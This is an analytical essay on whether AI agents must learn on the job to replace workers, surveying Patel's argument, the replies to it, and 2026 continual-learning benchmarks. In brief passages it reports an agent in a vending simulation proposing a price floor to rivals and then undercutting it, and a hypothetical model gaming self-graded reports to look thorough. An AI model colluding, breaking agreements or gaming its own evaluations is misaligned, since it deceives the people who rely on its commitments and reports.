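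A long context doesn't guarantee that the model will find what it needs, either. Anthropic reports that all models recall information less accurately as the context grows, though some decline more gradually than others. It expects this to remain a problem for the foreseeable future, at least where people want the best performance. The largest models in Sinha and colleagues' experiment were almost perfect after 100 turns when their history contained no mistakes, but a month of work involves far more than 100 one-word requests.

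A model with a long context may overlook the supplier's habit of billing twice even though it is somewhere in the text, while a model working from notes may never see it because no earlier session wrote it down. Larger context windows make hand-offs less frequent, so developers can reasonably use both long contexts and notes.

### What continuity adds to good records

In people, continuity of existence normally comes with memory, but there are a few exceptions. Henry Molaison had brain surgery for epilepsy in 1953 and afterwards could form almost no lasting memories of facts or events, a condition called anterograde amnesia. His intelligence was largely unaffected. The psychologist Brenda Milner and her colleagues reported in 1968 that he had a job mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard displays, and that after six months he could not describe the work or the place where he did it.

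Molaison could do this job because everything he needed was in front of him. He could not have kept a firm's books without detailed notes, even though he would have been the same man every day. Without memory, continuity seems to contribute very little to such work.

Other people remember facts well but cannot relive their past. In 2015, Daniela Palombo, Brian Levine and colleagues described this condition in three healthy adults and called it severely deficient autobiographical memory. The three led ordinary lives and learned normally when a task didn't depend on reliving past events. A bookkeeper with this condition could know that a supplier billed twice in March without being able to picture the afternoon when she found out.

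A note similarly gives an agent a fact without the experience behind it. The comparison is limited, because these people don't have to look up their facts and can still acquire skills, which notes may not be able to convey. Still, their lives suggest that ordinary work rarely depends on re-experiencing the past.

Even if an agent keeps good records, continuity might still matter for accountability. Accountability is one reason the wholesaler trusts her bookkeeper, who has to explain the accounts and bear the consequences if they are wrong. A complete log could help any later session explain a decision, perhaps more accurately than a person could from memory.

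Nobody can sue or dismiss a session that has ended, but it isn't clear that anyone could usefully punish an AI that had been running for ten years either. Accounting firms already deal with this problem when staff leave, because the firm remains responsible for their work. The client needs a lasting legal party to hold liable, but that party doesn't have to be the worker.

Trust depends on whether past behaviour predicts future behaviour. Two sessions with the same weights, scaffold and notes may well behave more alike than one person does before and after a bad night's sleep. A new version of the model threatens trust more than a new session does. When Anthropic replaced Sonnet 4.5 with Opus 4.5, the tendency to finish early disappeared. That was an improvement, but it shows that a good record with one version is weaker evidence about the next. For a customer who wants predictable behaviour,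 how long the developer will keep the version unchanged matters more than how long any session runs.

Continuity might also make agents keep their promises, since people often behave better when they expect to deal with each other again. The simulated vending competition offers little support for this. Vending Times reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it, even though they would all be competing for the rest of the year. But this was only one simulation, and the models wrote to each other under pseudonyms, so it is weak evidence about agents with a reputation to lose.

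Relationships are harder to replace with records. A new session can read everything the firm knows about a customer before it calls him about a late payment. But if he has dealt with the same bookkeeper for ten years, he may pay her before his other creditors because he would be embarrassed to let her down. The new session would learn about that loyalty from a log of their calls, but the customer might not feel any towards the session.

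## Does filling a job require learning on the job?

Good records let a new session carry on where the last one stopped, but they don't obviously make it better at the work. The bookkeeper sorts expenses in half the time she needed a year ago, and an employer who replaced her would lose that improvement as well as her memories. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, made the best-known case for treating AI's lack of such improvement as the main obstacle to automation in June 2025.

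### Patel's argument

Patel (2025) spent over a hundred hours building LLM tools to tidy his podcast's automatic transcripts, pick out clips worth posting and help him write essays. He rated their work five out of ten, even though these are short tasks that begin and end in text, which LLMs ought to do well. It bothered him more that the tools did not get better with practice, unlike the people he had hired.

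1. Workers are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise. Raw intelligence matters less.
2. Users can teach a model only by giving it written instructions.
3. Instructions cannot replace practice.
4. So a model hardly improves at a particular job, however long it does it.
5. So models will do many of a job's tasks tolerably well without replacing the employee.

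Patel's argument depends mostly on the claim that instructions cannot replace practice, which he supports with an analogy. A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. If the teacher instead sent each pupil away at the first mistake and wrote down what went wrong, the next pupil would have to read the notes and try to play Charlie Parker. No pupil would be able to play, however good the notes became.

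Patel grants that models learn within a session. When he writes an essay with one, its early suggestions are bad and he rewrites them himself, but after about four paragraphs it starts to make good ones. That learning disappears when the session ends. Compaction, which condenses the session into a summary, did not help much, because Claude Code would undo an improvement that had taken some effort if the summary left out the reason for it.

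Two of Patel's guests from Anthropic, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, thought that companies could automate white-collar work within five years even if AI progress stopped, because data on office tasks is easy to collect. Patel replied that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear in that case. Nobody can check his estimate, because progress did not stop. But even under his estimate, models that learn nothing on the job could replace a very large number of workers.

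He also made two forecasts that he would bet on at even odds. The first is that by 2028 an AI will be able to do his small firm's taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week, including chasing receipts and emailing people for missing invoices. The second is that by 2032 an AI will be able to learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person, so that after six months an AI video editor would understand his taste and his audience as well as a human editor would.

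Patel's doubts about the tax agent have little to do with learning on the job. He points out that an agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can score the attempt, and that developers have little recorded data of people using computers. His estimates, four years apart, therefore imply that a demanding week of paperwork doesn't require human-like learning, though a year in the job might.

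### How the argument changed

Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* added an argument from how AI companies behave. The companies were paying for training environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He reasoned that this is pointless if models will soon learn such skills on the job, and that if they won't, AGI is not close. He accepted that for common tools such as browsers, it is cheaper to teach a skill once than in every workplace, but he thought people underestimate how many skills are specific to one company.

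Patel's example came from a dinner where a biologist said her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel argues that nobody would build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task, whereas a person learns each from a few remarks. This is a better argument than the one about the companies' behaviour, because a company might teach its models Excel simply to earn money in the years before they can learn it by themselves.

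Patel also rejects the idea that businesses are just slow to adopt AI. He argues that firms hire strangers all the time, and that an AI as capable as a person would be easier to hire because it could read the company's files in minutes. He concludes that the models lack something important. That may be right, but it doesn't show that they lack learning. He would once have expected a model like Gemini 3 to automate half of knowledge work, and he predicts that by 2030 models will have made significant progress on learning but something else will turn out to be missing.

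He expected some company to release an early form of continual learning in 2026, and human-level learning to take another 5 to 10 years. Counting from that release gives a range of 2031 to 2036, so his earlier date of 2032 is near the optimistic end.

In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel doubts that AIs can do whole jobs as competently as people if they can only write notes from one session to the next. In this version of the analogy, an endless line of students adds to the notes, and still none of them plays well at the first attempt; at some point the experience has to go into the brain. This is a stronger claim than he made in the 2025 essay, which mainly described what present models can't do. Here he comes close to saying that some work strictly needs changes to the weights.

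Patel also seems to have changed his mind about who would benefit. In December he expected that the first company to make progress would not gain a runaway advantage, because rivals would copy it and the millionth AI consultant would learn little that the others had missed. In August he expected the leader's advantage to grow, because the best model would attract the most users and learn the most from them. Customers would hesitate to leave, since changing models would be like firing an employee with months of experience.

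### Whether notes can carry a skill

The saxophone analogy is persuasive partly because playing is a physical skill and every student in the analogy is a beginner. A new LLM session starts with a lot of general skill and lacks only what is specific to the job. It may be more like a professional saxophonist filling in with an unfamiliar band, who can do quite well with the sheet music and a page of notes.

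Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, doubts that the saxophone analogy holds even for beginners. A user can give a model hundreds of thousands of tokens at once, make far more available for it to look up, and write tools for it. The user can also send in the same student, in the same state of mind, any number of times. Mowshowitz is confident that with enough work he could write a program that made a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly. That would provide saxophone music even though the LLM had not learned to play.

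He thinks better technique would solve much of Patel's problem with essays. If four rewritten paragraphs are enough to teach a model Patel's style, Patel can save a collection of them and load it at the start of every session. Similarly, a comment in the code can explain why an optimisation is there, so that the reason survives compaction. (Mowshowitz says he doesn't know whether models reliably respect such comments yet.)

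Saved rewrites are a good answer to the claim that users can teach only through instructions, because an example can convey what its author couldn't put into words. The biologist could likewise save fifty labelled pictures of dots. Examples help less when no single one contains the lesson. A video editor may learn what an audience likes by seeing which episodes do well over several months, and it isn't obvious what anyone could save to pass that on.

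Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, discussed this with Patel in February 2026. He said that some of Anthropic's engineers no longer write any code themselves, and that unfamiliarity with a company's code is not among the main complaints he sees about Claude Code. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code serves as a written memory. Amodei took this as support for his view, saying that a new engineer may need six months to understand a codebase, while the model gets the same understanding by reading it. He thinks an AI video editor could do something similar by studying the earlier interviews, the edit history and the audience's comments, and by asking Patel's staff questions.

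If Amodei is right, whether an AI can fill a job without learning on the job depends on how much of the job's knowledge it can read. Code is a favourable case, but even there the record may have gaps. These gaps may be one reason AI helped the developers in He and colleagues' study less with older code.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, objects to using people as the standard. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, he compares Patel to critics who deny that models reason because they don't reason as humans do. He writes that developers are now trying to get from the Wright brothers' aeroplane to the Boeing 737 as fast as possible, rather than to build a bird. He expects language model systems to learn continually, but differently from people. He says that models already pick up subtle context very quickly and that ChatGPT's memory had become much more useful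 to him, so he expects larger systems with more context to produce something indistinguishable from human learning, without anyone solving it as a separate problem. He also says people may not want AI to replace workers, since it can augment their work instead.

Patel's complaint is about results, since his AI tools stay mediocre while his editors improve. Lambert's comparison doesn't answer it, because it would only refute a claim that AI must work the way people do. Lambert may be right that scaling will fix the problem, but that is a forecast. If AI only augments workers, employees keep their jobs, as Patel predicted.

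Patel's ratings give Lambert some support. In June 2025 he gave models five out of ten for a group of tasks that included finding clips, and in February 2026 he told Amodei that they managed perhaps seven out of ten at finding clips. These scores are casual, but they suggest that the models improved without learning on his job, presumably because their developers released better ones. He was still hiring people for the work.

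### A difference of degree

Patel considered training a model further by reinforcement learning, but thought it too unlike human learning because someone would have to build practice problems for each part of the job. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in a reply to Patel's first essay. He guesses that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly, because a colleague tells them or they see the result, and then adjusting. Developers could train a model on the same two kinds of feedback.

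Greenblatt thinks this would work less well for current models, partly because they are poor at judging their own work, especially when training rewards whatever they judge to be good. A bookkeeping model that graded its own reports might learn to write reports that merely looked thorough. Current models are also less sample-efficient than people, meaning they learn less from each example. A model may need hundreds of cases to learn what a person learns from one remark. Greenblatt regards both as differences of degree that developers are reducing. He also thinks that improving in-context learning may prove easier.

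He expected simple fine-tuning (further training on a modest set of examples) with a little reinforcement learning to be enough for Patel's podcast tools, but AI companies hadn't made this easy for customers. He argued that for most useful work, other problems limited models before the inability to learn on the job did. In software, models could not match people who had three hours for a task, usually because the models got confused or acted badly, not because they were new to the job.

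That objection was strong in mid-2025 but is weaker now that the best models' time horizons extend well past three hours. As developers fix other faults, failure to learn on the job becomes more likely to be the fault that remains.

Greenblatt agreed with much of the essay, including its doubt that AI would automate most white-collar work without further progress. He expected AI to automate AI research before it could learn at work as efficiently as the best people do, based on a rough calculation. A human brain may perform about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and the largest training runs would soon use 10²⁷, or more than 3,000 lifetimes. An AI that learned as much from each example as a person does, with the same amount of computation, would be vastly better than any human after such a run. So AIs only good enough for ordinary jobs will presumably learn less from each example, or use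 more computation to learn as much.

### Learning through many copies

Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems rapidly speed up AI research. Replying to the same essay, he roughly agreed with Patel about the tax agent but gave a 50% chance of flexible online learning by the end of 2028. *AI 2027* first describes a crude version of this, with developers fine-tuning the model every week, and later every day, on data that increasingly comes from the model's own work. Once AI codes better than the best programmers, Kokotajlo expects research to speed up so much that an advance that seems due in 2032 arrives within the year.

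Patel thought it very implausible that AIs without a child's learning abilities would discover how to build those abilities. Kokotajlo replied, in the comments on Patel's December essay, that the AIs only have to speed up the research people already do. If 5 to 15 years of work remained, he suggested, AI might reduce that to 1 to 3. A tool can help to invent something it cannot do itself, so his reply seems sound in principle. But his figures imply a fivefold speed-up, and METR's estimate for Anthropic in 2026 was about twofold. By December Kokotajlo himself expected events to take longer than in the scenario.

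Kokotajlo also argued that we should look at how fast all the copies of a model learn together. If a model needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a skill, 10,000 copies working at once would still gather that experience in a tenth of the time a person would take. The copies could also notice which skills customers needed and create training for those skills. He gives winning a war as an exception, because nobody can send 1,000 copies to learn from 1,000 different wars.

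The wholesale firm presents a similar problem to that war. It has only one customer who always pays late and whom the owner would hate to lose, so a model that needed 1,000 times the bookkeeper's experience of him could never get it. Frequent fine-tuning therefore has the same limit as Drexler's fleet of cars. To handle what is peculiar to one firm, a model must either rely on notes and context or be able to learn from very few examples.

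### What laboratory leaders expect

In the February interview with Patel, Amodei said that existing methods might be enough to produce a "country of geniuses in a data center". Training gives a model far broader knowledge than any person has, and a million tokens of context can hold days or weeks of human learning. He thought this would be enough to generate trillions of dollars in revenue, though he said there might be gaps. Anthropic was also working on continual learning, and he saw a good chance of solving it within a year or two. He gave about even odds that within one to three years an AI editor would be as good as a human editor who had worked with Patel for six months.

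Some of his staff sounded more confident. Transformer reports that Douglas predicted a satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026. In August 2026, Patel was still writing about what would change once such a solution arrived.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now leads Safe Superintelligence, gives learning a much larger role. He told Patel in November 2025 that a human being is not an AGI in the usual sense, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning. He pictures a superintelligence as an eager fifteen-year-old who knows little but is an excellent student and goes out to become a programmer or a doctor. On this view, deploying the AI would normally include a period of trial and error on the job. He expects present methods to keep improving for a while and then peter out.

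Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, goes further in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, where he says that all learning is continual and that people have only recently needed a special term for it. He finds it strange to claim PhD-level expertise for a system whose weights never change. Taken literally, this objection is too strong, because Drexler's scientist still has her expertise even though she can no longer form memories.

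Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have a better argument, called the big world hypothesis. They argue that the world is so much more complex than any mind in it that all knowledge is a rough approximation, so an agent must keep adjusting what it knows to the small part of the world it is in. This implies that a fixed system will always fall short somewhere, but not that the shortfall will be large enough to make a human worth hiring.

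These men are not disinterested. Amodei sells models with frozen weights, while Sutskever and Sutton have each founded a company to pursue other ideas.

### When a learner overtakes a fixed system

An invented example shows what the shortfall depends on. Suppose a new bookkeeper's monthly output after *t* months, as a share of what she will eventually produce, is

1 − 0.4 × e^(−*t*/3)

She starts at 0.6 and approaches 1. An AI that doesn't learn produces 0.8 from the first day. She draws level when 0.4 × e^(−*t*/3) = 0.2, which is after 3 × ln 2, or about 2.1 months. By then the AI has a lead in total output, and she needs until about 4.8 months to make it up. The solution for the total, *T*, comes from adding up her output over time:

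*T* − 1.2 × (1 − e^(−*T*/3)) = 0.8 × *T*

The AI's starting level makes a great difference.

| AI's constant output | Worker's monthly output is higher after | Worker's total output is higher after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9 months | 1.8 months |
| 0.8 | 2.1 months | 4.8 months |
| 0.9 | 4.2 months | 11.8 months |
| 0.95 | 6.2 months | 24 months |
| 1 or more | never | never |

An AI could remove much of people's advantage without learning as they do. If good notes raised it from 0.8 to 0.9, the worker would need almost a year, instead of five months, to match its total output.

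Staff turnover also reduces bookkeepers' advantage over the AI. If they left every 4.8 months and each replacement started again at 0.6, their average output would be 0.8, the same as the AI's. If they left every two years, it would be 0.95.

The effect of price depends on whether different workers' output can be added together. In expense sorting it can, because two slow sorters can do the work of a fast one. An AI that produces 0.8 for less than 80% of the wage therefore produces more per dollar than any worker in the example, even one who stays for decades. Learning can then affect the employer's choice only if the AI costs nearly as much as the person.

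Deciding which customers get credit is different, since two mediocre decisions do not add up to a good one. Suppose that there is room for only one decision-maker and that full output is worth *v* times the wage. Compared with a worker who stays two years, the AI loses the firm 0.15 × *v* in value, so the AI is the better choice only if its cost, as a share of the wage, is below

1 − 0.15 × *v*

If *v* is 2, the firm should prefer the AI only if it costs less than 70% of the wage. If *v* is above about 6.7, the firm should prefer the person even if the AI is free. Patel's argument therefore applies best to jobs that people hold for years and in which one person's judgement affects much more money than the salary, and least to work that consists of separate tasks and that people soon leave.

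An AI that learns on the job may also be too expensive for some employers. Patel calculates that a set of weights runs efficiently only when it is generating more than about 2,400 texts at once. A large company could generate that many with its own version of a model. A single user with personal weights, or a wholesaler with one bookkeeping agent, might get less than a hundredth of the efficiency, unless the learned changes fit into a small addition to weights that everyone shares.

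### How long people take to learn a job

The three-month figure in the formula is invented, and every time in the table scales with it. If learning took four times as long, the worker would overtake an AI at 0.8 after about 8 months and catch up in total after about 19. A longer learning period therefore helps a fixed AI at first, and helps the worker only if people who learn for longer also end up further ahead.

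Both sides rely on impressions of how long learning takes. Patel estimates six months for his editors, and he suggested to Sutskever that new researchers at Safe Superintelligence were probably "net productive" after about the same time. Mowshowitz says that in many jobs an employee isn't profitable for years. American doctors, for example, need a college degree and four years of medical school, followed by a residency that he says takes four years and loses money for the hospital. He also cites an estimate by Claude Opus that people spend an hour learning for every two hours they work, with a little less than half of that learning on the job. He finds the estimate reasonable, but it is a model's guess.

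These figures also do not all describe the same thing. Much of a doctor's training happens before the job begins and teaches knowledge that every hospital needs, which developers can put into a model before release. Profitability also depends on pay and on how much time senior colleagues spend teaching, so a highly paid researcher could learn quickly and still take a long time to repay the cost of hiring her.

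## Do present agents improve with experience?

Patel relied on his own impressions when he said that his AI tools did not get better with practice. In 2026 several research teams measured whether agents improve by giving them series of related tasks. Agents that kept a record of earlier tasks usually did better than agents that started afresh each time, but the benefit varied widely, and some records made agents perform worse.

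### Tasks with something to discover

A strong model may do well on every task in an ordinary test without learning anything from the earlier ones. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses six series of tasks built around facts that a model could not have learned in training. An agent has to discover these facts in the early tasks, and knowing them helps with the later ones. Two or three experts checked that each series was realistic and that a system with memory should improve.

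| Domain | Series | What an agent can discover | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Databases | 40 questions about an unfamiliar database | What its tables and columns mean | Queries saved |
| Software | 19 bugs in two Python projects | Where the important code and tests are | Steps saved |
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans of a frequency band | Which channels exist, including silent ones | Overlap with the true channels |
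| Disease | 20 sets of patient data from five studies | What drives survival across the studies | Improvement on a simple average |
| Poker | 120 hands against programmed opponents | Each opponent's habits | Profit |
| Sales | 12 yearly forecasts for a furniture retailer | How fast demand grows for each kind of product | Accuracy |

In the database series, for example, prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. After question 20, the researchers change the database, so some of what the agent has learned is no longer true. A bookkeeper has a similar problem when her firm changes its accounting software.

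To separate learning from general ability, Asawa and colleagues run each system twice. One run keeps its state, meaning whatever the system carries from one task to the next, and the other starts afresh on every task. They then calculate

gain = (score with state − score without state) / (maximum score − score without state)

A gain of 100% would mean that experience brought the system to the maximum. A negative gain means the system would have done better without its memories.

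Each database question allows 15 exploratory queries. A correct answer earns 1 minus the share of those queries that the agent used, and a wrong answer earns nothing. Claude Code, running the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 22.05 out of 40 when it kept its state and 8.20 when it did not, so its gain was

(22.05 − 8.20) / (40 − 8.20) = 13.85 / 31.80 ≈ 43.6%

If we count every wrong answer as 15 queries, experience reduced the agent's average from about 12 queries per question to under 7.

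### Plain context against memory software

Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average gain across the six domains, 25.4%, using plain in-context learning, which keeps the whole history in the context. Asawa and colleagues also tested systems that manage memory in other ways. The fairest comparison is between systems that used the same model, GPT-5.4.

| Way of keeping experience | Average gain | Cost of all six series |
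|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| Mem0, which extracts memories and retrieves relevant ones | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| Codex, a coding agent that compacts its history | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| ACE, which updates a playbook after each task | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
| A notepad that the model edits itself | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.30 |

Memory software seems to have given no reliable advantage over plain in-context learning. Asawa and colleagues go further and conclude that plain in-context learning outperforms dedicated memory systems, but Mem0 did equally well at the same price, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained slightly more with a notepad than with its whole history. The averages on Snorkel AI's public leaderboard, *Continual Learning Bench*, differ somewhat from the paper's. Mem0 is ahead of plain context there, and the GPT-5.4 notepad is at 15.6%, twice the paper's figure.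 Memory software might do better in a longer series, where keeping the whole history becomes expensive.

In late November 2026 the leaderboard still listed only the original 12 systems, so it doesn't show whether newer models such as GPT-6 Astra learn any better.

One pass through all 301 tasks cost only about $30 with Sonnet 4.6, or 10 cents per task. It cost $7.60 with Gemini 3 Flash, which still improved by 16.4%.

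### How experience went wrong

Asawa and colleagues describe two kinds of failure. In one, an agent gives recent results too much weight. One agent forecasting furniture sales decided it had overestimated demand for a king-size bed frame in New York, so it predicted flat sales for five years. After the next score, it decided it had underestimated demand and predicted growth of about 16% a year. A good analyst would have compared both results with the longer record.

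In the other kind of failure, the agent has useful information but does not apply it. One agent had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients, using a study that lacked the variables defining 28 of them. Earlier studies contained evidence about those variables. The agent decided that the definitions came from a different study and did not apply, and gave all 28 groups the same estimates.

An agent can do much worse when it keeps notes. In poker, Sonnet 4.6 won 115 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) over 120 hands with a notepad, but 317 when it forgot everything after each hand. The opponents changed several times, so its notes about one may have misled it about the next, although the scores alone are not enough to confirm this.

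Two other studies suggest ways to prevent such harm. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gave agents 12 rounds of code repairs and varied only which tasks could retrieve a learned skill. That difference alone determined whether a skill useful for one kind of repair helped or hurt overall. In the wholesaler's office, an agent should likewise apply a note about one supplier's double billing only to that supplier, and not reject every repeat order. Wang (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, reports that successive improvements to an agent added up only when the process also checked for lost abilities.

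### Faster starts for research agents

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that build machine-learning models improve with experience. The agents worked through nine series of three to five related problems, such as forecasting electricity use or finding a formula that fits some data. They had 30 minutes for each problem and could try as many solutions as they liked before choosing one. In one condition the agent kept the same session and files from problem to problem, and in the other it started afresh each time. Final scores run from 0 to 100.

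| Model | Final score from a fresh start | Change with experience | Minutes to first working solution, fresh | Minutes to first working solution, experienced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +7.6 | 16.3 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +0.2 | 9.2 | 8.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +0.4 | 18.7 | 9.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.9 | −0.9 | 11.1 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5 | −0.8 | 8.5 | 6.1 |

All five agents started faster with experience, but only Sonnet 4.6 finished with a clearly better average. A quarter of the way through the allotted time, the agents' best solutions scored an average of 24 points higher with experience than without it. By the deadline, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. Once Qin and colleagues discounted both the time to the first working solution and its quality, no agent had any advantage left. Experience seems to have helped the agents start, but not to improve their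 solutions afterwards. As in METR's comparison of newcomers and maintainers, unfamiliarity may mainly add a roughly fixed amount of time at the start.

Even Sonnet's improvement came mostly from two of the nine series. Its average change on the other seven was only about 1.2 points. Most comparisons were single runs, so luck may have played a part.

Another experiment replaced the continuing session with written lessons. Each session started afresh but received cards an agent had written about earlier problems in the same series, cards from an unrelated series, or no cards. Three of the four models produced better first solutions with relevant cards than with unrelated ones, but found good solutions more slowly over the whole half-hour. Final scores were mostly similar with either kind of card. In one case, very specific advice kept Sonnet using a weaker type of model.

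### Why the benefit varies

Asawa and colleagues found sizeable gains, while Qin and colleagues found almost none in most final scores. The results differ partly because the studies measured different things. In the database and software series of *Continual Learning Bench*, an agent scores higher if it uses fewer queries or steps, so a faster start raises its score. Qin and colleagues' research agents could use their full half-hour, and their final scores didn't depend on how quickly they reached them.

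Task series also differ in how much reusable material they contain. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) compared series of coding, research and language tasks built so that earlier solutions, evidence or procedures would be useful later with series that offered no such guarantee. When the series were built for reuse, how well agents learned new things clearly depended on their memory design. In the other series, memory often brought little gain and sometimes made agents worse, even though Shu and colleagues had developed a memory method that filters out unreliable experience.

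*ContinualSkillBench* found similar results. It has 100 connected subtasks in each of five domains, and working through them in order generally helped, though the size of the benefit varied widely by model and domain.

The value of experience therefore depends on the job as well as the agent. *Continual Learning Bench* shows what can happen when a job is full of undocumented facts that keep coming up. We don't know how many jobs are like that. The wholesaler's accounts are probably a mixture, since the same suppliers return every month but most invoices need no special knowledge.

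### Office assignments in sequence

*Continual Learning Exam* (CLE Team, 2026) comes closer to ordinary professional work. More than 50 experts wrote 120 series of five assignments each, covering 89 roles. In one series, a company sells chips based on an old processor design. The agent works out which later bug fixes matter, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, checks security and finally writes a notice for customers. Files and application records carry over from one assignment to the next. An agent must pass each assignment to unlock the next, and passing requires meeting every requirement on a list that averages 27 items.

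The best of 17 agents, Claude Code with Opus 5, completed 47.7% of the 600 assignments when it could revise a failed attempt once after feedback. It finished all five assignments in 28 of the 120 series. These scores are weak evidence that the agent learned poorly, because an agent that fails one assignment also loses credit for every later one in the series. The published pass rates imply that Opus 5 attempted only 378 assignments and passed 286 of them, or about 76%.

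An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each assignment would complete five in a row about 24% of the time, and Opus 5 did so 23.3% of the time. So its declining pass rate along the series is about what we would expect from an agent that neither improved nor got worse. However, later assignments have more requirements, which could hide some learning. Harder series also tend to end early, which could make the agent seem to learn more than it did.

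The median agent failed the first assignment in 37.5% of the series, even with a second attempt. Better memory of earlier assignments in the series could not have helped, because there were none.

The reported improvement from experience is also hard to interpret. Allowing feedback and a second attempt raised completion by a median of 5.3 percentage points, but anyone may do better on a second attempt at the same assignment. The CLE Team acknowledges that measuring the value of retained knowledge would require a matched run that resets the agent's memory to its starting state before each series.

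The software around a model clearly affects how much work it completes. The same six models completed an average of 28.2% of assignments with the Hermes-Agent scaffold and 16.8% with OpenClaw. Better memory may explain part of the difference, but so may better tools or instructions.

The grading adds some noise. An AI grader agreed with human judgements on 96.9% of individual requirements. If its errors were independent, more than half of all 27-item lists would contain at least one error, and one error can be enough for perfect work to be marked as a fail.

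### What a low gain can mean

An agent may gain little from experience because it learns badly or because its first attempt is already good. In Qin and colleagues' study, the newer Opus 5 scored 79.9 without experience, while the older Sonnet 4.6 scored 77.9 with it. If this pattern continued, developers could reduce the need for learning on the job by releasing better models, at least for problems an agent can solve from scratch.

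Asawa and colleagues divide an agent's improvement by its room for improvement, which corrects for good first attempts only if the maximum is realistic. In their software series, an agent reaches the maximum by fixing every bug in a single step, which even the project's maintainers could hardly do. Sonnet 4.6 with plain context had a gain of 22.6% in that series. If the maximum were set at ten steps per bug, the same performance would be a gain of 35%.

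A high gain can also mislead. In the disease series, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain of the 12 systems and also the lowest score. It started so badly that it could improve a great deal and still do worse than simply answering with the study's overall average for every group of patients.

Human results would help with both problems. A gain of 43.6% on the database questions would look poor if skilled people improved by 80%, but excellent if they improved by 45%. Snorkel AI says work on human baselines for some of the tasks is under way.

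The series are also short compared with a year in a job. *Continual Learning Bench* has 12 to 120 tasks in each series, and Qin and colleagues' longest series lasts two and a half hours. *MetaClaw* (2026) is longer, with 934 questions over 44 simulated workdays, or about two months of employment. Longer series would give agents more to learn, but also more outdated notes that could mislead them.

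These benchmarks mostly tested agents with frozen weights, so their results are evidence about contexts, notes and other stored records. They do not show how well the same models would do if their weights changed as they worked.

### Testing whether learning is the limit

Patel's claim that missing on-the-job learning is what holds AI back needs a comparison with other possible faults. One way to make it would be to measure four workers on the same real job:

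- an experienced person, with score *H*
- an agent starting afresh, with score *A*₀
- the same agent after months of its own experience, with score *A*₁
- the same agent starting afresh but with a full written briefing on everything the experienced person can explain, with score *A*ᵦ

The agent's initial shortfall then divides into two parts:

*H* − *A*₀ = (*A*ᵦ − *A*₀) + (*H* − *A*ᵦ)

The first part of the gap is what the agent lacked because nobody had told it, and the second is what remains after the briefing. Suppose the person scores 90 and the fresh agent scores 60. If the briefing raises the agent to 85 but months of experience raise it only to 65, the agent can do most of the job once it is told what it needs to know, but it is failing to learn this from experience. That would support Patel's claim, especially if newer models had the same problem. If the briefing raises the agent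 only to 65, its main weakness is probably something else, such as poor judgement or unreliable work.

However, Patel thinks that instructions cannot convey some skills. If so, the briefed agent would fail at those skills for lack of practice. A fifth worker could help to detect this. This worker would be a capable newcomer who gets the same briefing and then does the job for several months. If the newcomer starts at about the agent's level and reaches 90 while the agent stays at 65, the newcomer is learning something from practice that the agent did not get from the briefing or its own records. If the newcomer also stays near 65, the experienced person's advantage may come from talent or training that a few months in the job would not provide.

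The clearest evidence against the claim would be fresh agents that matched experienced people across whole jobs. Those jobs would have to involve private information and delayed results, because self-contained tasks may not require what an experienced person has learned.

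## Can an AI learn enough without changing its weights?

The agents in these benchmarks stored what they learned in notes and long contexts, and their gains were uneven. Better notes might close the gap with people, or some of what people learn at work might be possible to store only in a brain's connections or a network's weights. The safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued for the second view in March 2026, based on what a network can do with frozen weights.

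### Why a frozen model might stop learning

Byrnes's main example of learning is a deep Q network, the kind of program that DeepMind taught to play Atari games in 2013. It starts with random weights, plays a game and adjusts its weights according to the results. It improves the longer it runs, with no expert to copy, and later lessons build on earlier ones. Byrnes thinks people who propose longer contexts and better notes are solving the smaller problem of keeping track of information. He says that no set of notes could replace the twenty years in which a 15-year-old becomes a leading expert, and that no context window could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

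His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose developers train a transformer to predict every move of a deep Q network while the network learns the game Breakout over a million rounds of training. They then freeze the transformer and let it play on by itself.
2. To go on improving as the network would, the transformer has to reproduce the effect of a long series of weight changes. It can use only its activations, the temporary numbers that it calculates as it runs.
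3. An ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could work out the network's learning rule and run it. Training a transformer searches only among the things that a transformer with fixed weights can do, and Byrnes thinks that running a different large learning algorithm for millions of steps is not one of them.
4. So the only practical way to find out what millions of updates lead to is to carry them out.

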